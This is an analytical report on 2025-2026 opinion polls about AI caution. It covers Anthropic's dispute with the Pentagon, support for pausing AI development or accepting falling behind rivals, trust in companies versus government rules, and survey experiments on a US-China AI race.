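The wording and the date both changed between the top and bottom of the table. ITIF's respondents answered before the administration had punished anyone, and the March respondents answered afterward. The figures don't show how much of the widening came from naming Hegseth and how much came from two weeks of news. The last row is also a poor measure of what people think about safety limits, because Democrats who prefer Anthropic to Hegseth may mostly be rejecting Hegseth, and Republicans who prefer Hegseth may be supporting the administration.

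Party doesn't explain all the differences in opinion. In the Demand Progress poll, 52% of Republicans opposed forcing AI companies to grant unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data. But in Quinnipiac's survey, Republicans supported AI target selection by 56% to 27% and military surveillance for security purposes by 61% to 23%. Many Republicans seem to accept a company's refusal when the government would be analysing Americans' own data, but to like it much less when the AI would be used in war.

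Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and some of the Trump voters who wrote comments for Change Research thought a company that takes the government's money should let the government use what it paid for. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to hold the fork in their right hand. These voters objected to restricting a customer, so their complaint has little force against a developer that spends longer testing a model before selling it to anyone.

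### OpenAI's deal and the questions

ITIF's respondents answered three days before OpenAI announced its deal, so they couldn't have taken it into account. Change Research and Data for Progress polled after the deal, but the questions they describe don't mention it. Some of their respondents will have known about it from the news, but probably few weighed it, since few people had followed the dispute closely in February.

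The exception is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April. They heard that Anthropic had refused the two uses and that the Pentagon had then blacklisted it and "signed a deal with rival company OpenAI instead". They then answered the question "What do you think about AI being used in war?"

A respondent could answer that question at length without mentioning Anthropic. Slingshot Strategies reports that people in different parties praised the refusal, but doesn't say how many did. One young Democrat in Ohio called OpenAI "traitors to humanity". Earlier in the same survey, most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart.

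These polls therefore can't even set an upper limit on unconditional support, and it's hard to guess which way a reminder of OpenAI's deal would have moved the answers. Someone persuaded by the argument for matching would see little point in a refusal that leaves the Pentagon with much the same technology from another supplier. But someone worried about national security might find the refusal easier to accept, because if OpenAI fills the gap, the military loses little and most of the loss falls on Anthropic. The second reaction makes less sense in a race to build better models, where the worry is that the careless developer gets ahead.

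### A dispute over use

Anthropic's limits restricted what one customer could do with Claude but did not slow the development of the next Claude, so respondents could support the limits without accepting that a careful developer would fall behind technically. The dispute was also with a government, so respondents could have backed Anthropic because they disliked state compulsion, surveillance, autonomous weapons or President Trump.

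Opinion also varied with people's general view of AI. In YouGov's poll, people who expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society favoured the companies' right to restrict by 52% to 18%. Those who expected positive effects were split, 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. The first group was about three times as large as the second, so some of the support for Anthropic may have reflected a wish for less AI.

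Many of the same Americans wanted their country to keep up with other nations on AI weapons. In ITIF's survey, 71% agreed that the United States should work on AI-controlled weapons, both to learn how they function and to be ready for an enemy that has them, even if American forces never deploy any. Gallup reports that support for American AI-enabled weapons depends on other nations developing them first. These views are compatible with letting one company refuse, as long as the country has other suppliers.

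Support for restraint may also weaken once people hear exactly what the military would lose by it. Slingshot Strategies told its respondents that the military said it had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. A plurality supported this, although answers to the general question about AI in war had been mostly hostile. The administration's case against Anthropic was similarly concrete. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Pentagon's concern that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. The polls described the military's side more abstractly, as "national security" or "military advantage", and a more specific description might well have lost Anthropic some support.

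OpenAI's training pause in August and Anthropic's six-week delay in November would make better subjects for a poll on unilateral restraint. In both cases the developer slowed its own work while competitors could continue, and no government official was demanding the opposite, so respondents would be less likely to answer a different question from the one asked.

### What customers did

Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). Claude's American downloads jumped in the days right after OpenAI announced its deal, according to Digiday.

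The downloads provide evidence that the polls don't, because many people who switched had presumably just heard that one company had refused and another had signed. But installing a free app takes a minute and doesn't require giving up ChatGPT. Weeks of headlines also introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it, some of whom will have installed it out of curiosity rather than approval.

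A small minority of people can also change an app's download ranking. A million new installations would amount to fewer than one in 200 American adults. Digiday, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, reports 10 million daily users for Claude and around 900 million users for ChatGPT. The two counts may not cover the same period, but Claude clearly started from a much smaller base.

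Cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions would be somewhat better evidence, since people who cancel give up something they chose to pay for. But they sacrifice little if they can switch immediately to a comparable chatbot. To learn whether customers will make a significant sacrifice, a researcher would need to see whether they stay with the careful developer after its rivals release a clearly better model.

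The street protests were aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) pictures a display that protesters set up in front of the Capitol on 6 March against OpenAI's Pentagon decision. Protesters are not a representative sample of the public, but their choice of target suggests, as the downloads do, that a developer can face a backlash for stepping in where another has refused. Anthropic lost government business but gained consumers, so its limits cost it less than the lost contract alone would imply.

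## Polls that make falling behind the price of caution

Anthropic remained among the leading developers despite its refusal. The news outlet Politico commissioned a poll about falling behind in the technology itself. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Public First, a London consultancy, asked more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries whether AI development should pause and whether their own country should accept falling behind others for the sake of safety. The second question concerns a country, rather than a company, giving up a technological advantage to its rivals.

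The interviews began just after Amodei published his call for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Alarm about AI was unusually high that week, so the results may show support for caution near a peak.

### A pause or more benefits

Respondents chose between pausing further AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already advanced enough, and continuing it because it will bring significant benefits. According to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. In each country, 30% to 40% wanted to continue.

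More people chose the pause than the alternative in all six countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* calls this a majority, but only the British figure passes 50%, and by less than the margin of error.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American answers, from 2,064 adults, by how people voted in 2024:

| Position | All US adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
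|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |

Trump voters were close to evenly split. If they made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the gap between their two answers is around seven points, so the four-point lead for a pause could be chance. The lead among all adults is far too large to be chance. Americans who voted for neither candidate, or didn't vote, must have answered "don't know" much more often than either candidate's voters, because that answer was more common in the whole country than in either group.

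The parties differ far less on a pause than they did over Anthropic and Hegseth. Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to choose a pause, while Democrats were 64 points more likely than Republicans to side with Anthropic in the Change Research poll. Respondents to the pause question didn't have to side against a member of the administration.

Many people who fear AI did not choose a pause. In the same American sample, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. These groups total 63%, but 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of American adults see a moderate or greater risk of extinction and did not choose one. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk, and some may not know what to do. Others may believe a pause is useless if rivals carry on, which is the argument for matching them.

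The share of people who fear AI exceeds the share who support a pause by 17 points among Trump voters and 14 points among Harris voters. If worry about rivals were the main reason Trump voters don't support a pause, their gap should be much larger than that of Harris voters. Most of the party difference on pausing therefore seems to come from how dangerous people think AI is. These totals are crude evidence, since they don't show how the fearful respondents answered the question about a pause.

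The question also left open who would pause, so the 48% probably includes people who would withdraw their support if China refused to stop.

### Letting other countries get ahead

In a separate question, respondents chose between accepting that their country might fall behind others in AI if it moved more responsibly and safely, and insisting that it keep up even if that meant taking risks. In several of the six countries, topontiki.gr reports, more people accepted falling behind than rejected it. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% accepted it, according to Dima (2026) in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not let other countries overtake it.

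This question comes closer than the pause question to asking about unilateral restraint by a country. A country can fall behind by being careful only if others are less careful or faster, so anyone who accepts falling behind accepts that rivals have not held back as much. Everyone who supports national restraint unconditionally should choose the cautious answer, so they make up at most about 53% of the public in Canada and Britain.

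In Britain, 51% wanted a pause and 53% would accept falling behind. Support didn't drop when the question raised the possibility that other countries wouldn't pause, but many supporters of the pause may still have been counting on them to join in. The first question set a pause against significant benefits, while the second set falling behind against taking risks, which is a much less attractive choice. The second question could therefore have attracted enough new supporters to make up for those it lost.

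Among Trump voters, 40% wanted development to continue and 44% wanted a pause. When the question mentioned other countries, nearly half wanted the country to keep up despite the risks. The mention of other countries may have raised support for the faster option by several points, or the change may come from the rest of the wording and from sampling error. The figures don't show that Trump voters contradicted themselves, because the shares who wanted a pause and who wanted to keep up add up to less than 100% and could be entirely different people.

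Digi24's American figure for this question covers only Trump voters. Just under half of them insisted on keeping up, even though they have more reason to do so than most Americans. Trump himself opposes a slowdown because China might gain from it, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Falling behind also means something different in each country. The European Union has almost no company that builds the most capable models, and topontiki.gr names the French firm Mistral as its main candidate. A German who accepts falling behind may be accepting her country's current position. Britain and Canada might fall behind mainly the United States, an ally, and still be able to buy American models. For Americans, the country that gets ahead would probably be China, and the loss would include military power. The 53% in Canada and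 Britain is therefore weak evidence of what Americans would accept.

People also disagree about who is ahead now. Public First found in June that many people, even in key American allies, believe Chinese models lead the world, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. Someone who thinks their side has already lost the lead may see less to lose by being careful, or more reason to hurry. Answers to the Politico question don't show which of these reactions people had.

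Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, dismissed the whole poll as a typical technology panic. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. According to Dima, Chilson expects fear to ease as people gain experience with AI. If he is right, people will become less willing to fall behind as they learn what they would be giving up.

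So far, Americans have grown more negative about AI as AI products have become far more common. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that negative views in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Chilson may still be right about individuals who have never tried these products, but the trend makes it risky to assume that wider use will improve public opinion.

### Slower, but faster than China

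The day after Public First finished, YouGov began interviewing 2,051 American adults for CBS News. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought that the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China does.

A person could hold both views by believing that American developers can slow down and still improve their models faster than Chinese developers do. Suppose the Americans improve their models by ten units a year and the Chinese by six. The Americans could slow to seven and still be faster. But the amount of caution this person supports depends on China's pace. If Chinese developers sped up to nine, she would want the Americans to speed up again.

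An agreement with China would also make the answers compatible. If both countries slowed down together, the United States could go as slowly as it liked and remain ahead. This would be support for slowing down on the condition that China did too, but nothing in CBS News's account suggests that respondents had such a deal in mind.

Others may have been thinking of different kinds of AI, since the word "development" covers them all. CBS News found wide concern about jobs alongside a belief that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Someone could want AI to spread more slowly through offices and also want a faster American effort in medicine or defence.

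It is also possible that few people hold both views. If 60% of the public wanted to slow down and 60% wanted to outpace China (invented figures), as few as 20% could want both. The other 80% could be two camps, one worried about AI and the other about China.

Finally, people may want both things without having decided which matters more.

CBS News attributes the low support for stopping AI altogether partly to the need to compete. That is plausible, and it would mean that fear of China limits how much caution people want without removing the wish for it. To support this explanation, the pollsters would have to show that people who care most about beating China are also the least willing to slow down. Their published analysis instead links general pessimism to the expectation that AI will take jobs. The data therefore support the finding that most Americans reject both a complete stop and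 a loss to China, but they don't show which of these ways of combining the two answers is common.

CBS News could have learned more by asking everyone who wanted a slowdown whether they would still want one if China did not slow down.

Within a few days of each other, Politico's poll found 48% of Americans in favour of a pause and CBS News's found very few in favour of stopping completely. A pause is temporary, which explains part of the difference. CBS News also offered the option of slowing down, whereas Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing. Some of those who chose the pause probably wanted slower development and picked the closest option.

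### What a question includes

Americans can say AI is moving too fast without having to accept a tradeoff, and half or more do in polls from 2026, though the figures vary widely. In May, over 70% said AI was advancing too quickly in a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov that Axios reports, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said so. In October, 64% of adults did in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described by Ortutay and Sanders. The figures fall and then rise, so the differences more likely come from samples and wording than from a trend.

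People still seem to favor caution when told it would slow AI progress. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Gallup found the same year that most Americans would keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed AI development. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. Given that aim, SCSP had no reason to want this result, which makes the finding more credible.

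But a delayed breakthrough is a vague loss, because respondents don't know which medicine will arrive late or whether they would have needed it. Neither question included a competitor who would make the breakthrough first.

A December 2025 Fox News poll asked American voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely than others to prefer caution, but a majority of every group preferred it.

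So just mentioning China doesn't turn most American voters against caution. But the question gave China as a reason to go fast without saying that a careful country would lose, so a voter could choose care and assume the United States would stay ahead anyway. The word "careful" is also flattering, and few people would say they are against it. The Politico question was harder because respondents had to accept losing, and only a little over half of those in Canada and Britain did.

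The table compares the main choices. Different people answered the questions at different times, so the differences between rows do not measure the effect of each change in wording.

| Choice | Respondents | Chose caution | Chose speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI | US likely voters, September 2026 | 68% | 25% | Common Dreams |
| Pause, or continue for the benefits | US adults, September 2026 | 48% | 31% | The Blaze |
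| A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | US voters, December 2025 | about 80% | about 20% | Fox News |
| Accept falling behind for safety, or keep up despite the risks | Adults in Canada and the UK, September 2026 | 53% in each | not given | Dima |

Data for Progress, which had also polled on the Pentagon dispute, ran the poll in the first row. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by two progressive members of Congress. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems. Support was 20 points higher than for the pause in Politico's poll that same month. According to Common Dreams, 63% of Republicans supported the bill, while 44% of Trump voters chose Politico's pause.

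The alarm of mid-September can't explain this, because Data for Progress published its figures only one day after the Anthropic researcher resigned and must have done most or all of its interviews beforehand. The likelier cause is that people who opposed Politico's pause were choosing significant benefits, while people who opposed the bill were opposing safety rules. Politico's poll also had 22% who didn't know, three times the share without an answer in the Data for Progress poll. Some of that gap may be because likely voters hold firmer views than adults in general.

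A federal law of this kind would bind developers in the United States but not in China. Supporters of the bill were therefore backing unilateral restraint by their country, whether or not they realised it. The 68% figure is a poor estimate of how many would still support the bill after hearing a senator say that China will use the time to take the lead.

Balara (2026) reported a further Fox News poll in May, in which most voters wanted the government to put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. This is the same preference for caution, but here the alternative was innovation, which is easier to give up in a survey than a lead over China. In the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, while about eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control.

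Taken together, the polls suggest that support for caution depends less on whether a question names a rival than on whether it asks people to accept falling behind. Large majorities choose caution when it means delay, and a majority of Americans do so even when China is given as the reason for speed. Support looks much less secure when people are told their country may actually fall behind. This reading is tentative because the comparison spans countries with very different stakes.

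### From countries to companies

These polls suggest that a government that wanted to slow its country's AI industry would have a fair amount of public support in Canada and Britain, and probably some in the United States. An American government would also face opposition from a large group of voters, since nearly half of those who voted for Trump would rather take risks than be overtaken.

Polls about countries don't measure support for a single careful developer. That support might be higher than any of the figures for countries, since a country loses much less when one of its companies falls behind than when the whole country does.

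But the benefit is smaller too. Suppose five American developers have equally dangerous models. A national pause stops all five. A pause by one company removes at most a fifth of the danger from American models, and less if its customers move to the other four. A British respondent may accept falling behind because she expects a careful government to make life in Britain safer. She doesn't have that reason to support one company's pause if every product she worries about remains on sale.

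Support for holding back could therefore be higher or lower for companies than for countries, depending on what people had in mind when they accepted falling behind. Those who were mainly concerned about the loss should be more willing to let a company hold back alone. Those who accepted the loss for the sake of safety should be less willing, unless they think other companies will follow. The polls did not measure either motive.

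The Axios Harris question comes closest to the subject because it was about companies. But it was about companies in general, so the 77% who wanted them to go slowly could have assumed that all of them would.

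## Whether people want companies or governments to set the limits

People who want AI companies to go slowly may be assuming that all of them will, and a law could make that true. In several surveys since 2025, most Americans have preferred limits that bind every developer to limits that companies choose for themselves. People can prefer a law and still want a careful company to stay careful until there is one, so this preference doesn't necessarily mean that the public sees little point in one developer holding back. The surveys mostly concern AI companies in general, and few of them name a rival or state what a company would lose.

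### Trust in developers

For the largest of these surveys, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure for independent experts was the highest, at 43%.

Americans trusted governments only slightly more than the companies. The federal government and international bodies were each trusted by 20%, and state and local government by 19%. Yet 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans. At least half of Americans therefore want the government involved but don't trust the federal government to make the decisions.

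Respondents also picked the three measures they thought would do most to keep AI development in humanity's interest. Legal liability for harm came first, with 47%, followed by putting safety over growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). Liability and watchdogs constrain a company from outside. A company could put safety over growth voluntarily, or a law could require the whole industry to do it, so the 44% probably includes people with either in mind. The 27% understates how many would accept slower development, because anyone who ranked three other measures higher could not choose it.

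The sponsor is an AI developer that has proposed mandatory safety testing, so it had a reason to welcome support for regulation. The 15% figure is easier to believe because the sponsor had no such reason to want it.

Many people also distrust the rules that developers propose. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 43% thought companies designed such proposals mainly to benefit themselves by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought the main aim was to protect the public, 15% thought the motives were equal, and 33% were unsure. A few weeks later, in July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described what three industry leaders wanted. Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, and Sam Altman of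 OpenAI wanted an international forum to certify companies and countries.

These respondents were judging proposed rules, not a company's own conduct. Someone can suspect Anthropic of wanting a licensing law to keep out competitors and still be glad that it tests its models. The suspicion is a bigger problem for a developer that offers to slow down if the law makes everyone else do the same, since many people will see the offer as an attempt to hold back smaller firms.

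### Required and voluntary limits

The AI Policy Institute, which runs polls on AI regulation, put the choice between binding and voluntary limits to voters directly. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, mostly with forced choices that paired each option with its strongest objection:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
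|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support was weaker among voters under 35, only half of whom preferred required review. The respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the results, which is the same in other polls.

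In a Verasight poll that offered no neutral answer, 89% favoured requiring independent review before companies deploy their most powerful systems. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority in an autumn Quinnipiac poll favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the figure as 86%, even if the benchmarks slowed development. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Any slowdown would affect every company under the rules, so these respondents weren't asking one developer to slow down alone.

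Americans agree much less about who should do the monitoring. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports a survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026. The most popular choice was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, at 23%, compared with 18% for an industry coalition, and one in five people were unsure. Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily AI users, but that figure fits its other results only as a share of the whole sample.

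When Verasight asked in June who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. This seems to conflict with ITIF's February poll, in which a majority would have let companies restrict military uses of their AI. Both results would make sense if people tend to side with whoever is more cautious. In February the companies wanted the tighter limits, while in June many respondents may have pictured the government stopping a dangerous release, a power that 81% of them wanted it to have. This explanation is a guess, because Verasight didn't specify which side wanted more caution. If it is right, the 49% result is not evidence that the public opposes developers whose limits are stricter than the law requires.

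The June poll took place during a new dispute between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the model's safety, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Many Americans had sympathized with Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, but few of them seem to think it should judge the safety of its own products.

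### People who use AI every day

Just Capital found that 78% of daily AI users supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72% of all adults. Neil Chilson, who dismissed the Politico poll as a technology panic, had expected people to worry less about AI once they used it more. Daily users were also more likely to think that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if AI development paused (46%, compared with 33% overall).

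Since 78% and 46% add up to 124%, at least 24% of daily users must have both supported a slowdown and regarded Chinese competition as a major problem. This is useful evidence about a national slowdown, because these people supported caution even though they were aware of a foreign rival. They may still have wanted all American developers to slow down together.

Anthropic found the opposite pattern among what it calls integrated users, the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home. They were much less likely than other people to say AI development should slow or stop. The results may differ because Just Capital's question described the slowdown as a time for careful evaluation, and people who rely on AI at work have a reason to want reliable releases. The surveys also defined heavy use differently and took place at different times, and Just Capital's sample wasn't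 random. So it isn't clear whether using AI makes people more or less patient with a developer that delays a release. Anthropic's integrated users were still about as likely as everyone else to want government involvement (74% versus 71%).

### The same ban with two different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute also asked about building AI data centres in the respondent's area. Given a choice between a ban and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centres. The pollsters then replaced the second option with data centres whose AI systems would be subject to safety, security and transparency rules, with protections for workers such as retraining. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centres.

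The ban was worded identically in both pairings, as the AI Policy Institute points out, so the 19-point fall came from the change in the alternative. Many people evidently chose the ban because they disliked unregulated data centres more. The new alternative offered several things, including safety rules and worker retraining, so the figures don't show which of them won those people over.

The choices about AI itself in the table follow the same pattern. Voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. The ban was a popular second choice, which the first comparison alone could not show.

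Restraint by one developer could also be a popular second choice. Voters' preference for required review over voluntary review doesn't show whether they would prefer voluntary review to none if nothing required it.

### Who writes the rules and what the rules are for

A conjoint experiment makes it possible to compare how much people care about a rule's author with how much they care about its purpose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from every pair. The computer varied three features at random:

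- The purpose was to strengthen people's safety or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- The regulation would apply at the national or the international level.

Across all seven countries, a safety purpose made people 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Having technology firms write the rules made them 2.9 points less likely to choose it, and international rules made them 2.9 points more likely. The features hardly interacted, so their effects can simply be added:

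share choosing a proposal = 43.7% + 12.5 (if for safety) − 2.9 (if by firms) + 2.9 (if international)

This gives the following shares for national rules, with the American ones calculated in the same way from the American effects:

| Proposal for national rules | All seven countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, written by governments | 56% | 60% |
| Safety, written by technology firms | 53% | 57% |
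| Innovation, written by governments | 44% | 43% |
| Innovation, written by technology firms | 41% | 40% |

People chose safety rules from companies more often than innovation rules from governments, which suggests that the public sees some value in limits that companies set. Most respondents seem to care more about whether a rule protects them than about who wrote it.

The preference for government is also much weaker here than in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The American effect of 2.8 points implies that respondents picked the government's version only about 52 or 53 times in 100 when the two proposals had different authors. In the poll, 72% of those who gave an opinion preferred government-led standards. Those voters saw only one difference between the options, presented with arguments, and were thinking about the most advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also had a safety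 purpose to consider, which seems to have mattered more to them than who wrote the proposal. The results were much the same among people who passed a demanding attention check, so careless answers don't explain the contrast.

Views on who should write the rules also varied between countries. Chinese respondents were 10.5 points less likely to choose a proposal if firms would write the rules, while Brazilians were 2.6 points more likely. Safety raised support by 22 points in Britain but by about one point in China, where the effect could be due to chance.

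Lundgren and Tallberg described international regulation to respondents as rules agreed by many countries, without specifying which ones, and didn't tell those who saw a national proposal what other governments would do. An American could choose the international version because she assumed China had joined, or reject it because she assumed China would cheat. The effect among Americans was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, but opposite reactions like these may have offset each other. The experiment also didn't include a company acting alone, since "technology firms" meant self-regulation by the industry. It therefore can't show whether support for limits on a country or a developer depends on rivals accepting limits too.

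### Fear of China and trust in American companies

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, looked at how a foreign rival affects trust. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the monitoring of the most capable AI systems at six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business came next, ahead of private firms and the US government.

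Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion. But some people who chose it may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list, which would fit the low scores in Anthropic's survey. Also, the question was about running the systems, and a person might trust a private firm to run an AI model but want someone else to set its limits.

People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI tended to trust American institutions more. For each extra point of concern on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about 14% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 11% higher. People who thought monitoring was important tended to favor multinational partnerships over private firms. These are associations, not experimental results, but they suggest that Americans who worry about China see American AI companies partly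 as a national asset. They might trust a developer more but be less willing to let it slow down.

### What people would want without a law

Some people support restraint by an AI company whatever its rivals do, and others support it only if rivals show restraint too. Both groups may want a law that covers all developers, so they can give the same answer to every question about binding rules. Both may prefer required review to voluntary review, for example, and mandatory standards to no regulation. They disagree only about what a careful company should do when its rivals have no safeguards and no law requires any. The large majorities for binding rules include an unknown share of each group.

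The answers of the 22% who chose voluntary review don't resolve this either, because some of them may want no safeguards at all, while others may admire a company that holds back but object to the government forcing it to.

The result closest to the missing comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute, which found that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, while 8% disagreed. The statement makes no exception for a company trying to keep up with its rivals. But respondents only had to agree or disagree with an appealing statement, and many probably never considered what would happen if one company followed it and the rest did not.

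Some people reject the argument for matching rivals when they think about it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, took part in the Associated Press poll of October 2026. When asked about competition with China, she told the Associated Press that she couldn't understand why Americans should be less humane just because "they're doing it, so we have to do it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Her remark supports restraint by a country whatever its rivals do, though one interview can't show how common that view is.

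A temporary ban was popular as a second choice, but it would also stop a developer's American rivals. Voters who chose it over no regulation didn't have to accept one company losing business to another, so their choice doesn't show whether they would support a developer that keeps safety limits when its rivals do not.

### Distrust of voluntary promises

If so few people trust AI companies, many may not believe a company that promises to keep its limits when rivals do not. They would then see little value in the promise, even if they would approve of a company that kept it. Low support for voluntary limits in a survey could reflect this disbelief as much as a wish for developers to match their rivals.

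Doubting a developer's promise to keep its safeguards does not by itself give anyone a reason to want them gone. A voter might think there is a 30% chance that the developer will keep its promise. She should expect less protection from that promise than from a law the government enforces, but more than from a developer that has announced it is dropping its safeguards.

People who distrust AI companies can come to oppose a voluntary promise if they think it will replace a law. El Balad reports that the autumn Quinnipiac results came out just after President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary measures, including independent evaluation of models, without new binding federal rules. In that poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voter who sees the agreement as a way to avoid regulation could oppose it and still want every company to go through with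 the evaluations.

A developer could try to overcome the disbelief by letting outsiders check its work and publish what they find. Support for independent review was nearly unanimous in Verasight's poll, which suggests that people would value such checks, although the question was about requiring them of every company. Slowing down may also earn some trust by itself. In the Just Capital survey, 55% of adults, and 72% of daily users, expected a slowdown to increase their trust in AI models. They were predicting their reaction to a general slowdown in AI development, and might give a single company less credit for slowing down, particularly if they suspected its model wasn't ready to sell.

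## Survey experiments on rivals that arm with AI

None of the polls so far shows how much a rival's conduct alone changes what people want. Survey experiments on military AI have come closer by varying what people hear about a rival. In these experiments, both the side that holds back and its rival are countries rather than companies, and the loss from holding back is a weapon or a military lead.

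### Messages about a race with China

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, reports an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran on 2,000 US adults in 2018. Everyone read that an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Zhang and Dafoe then divided the sample at random into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read a further message, which GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* gives in full:

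- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official claimed that China had assembled the basic components for winning the race.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they didn't fully understand or couldn't control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the likeliest cause of a third world war.
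- The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and thought that researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

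The table shows the share who agreed with each statement and how far each message moved the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The averages leave out people who didn't know.

| Extra message | Agree: invest | Agree: cooperate | Change in average, invest | Change in average, cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | – | – |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% | −0.09 | −0.11 |
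| War risk | 46% | 50% | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% | −0.01 | +0.05 |

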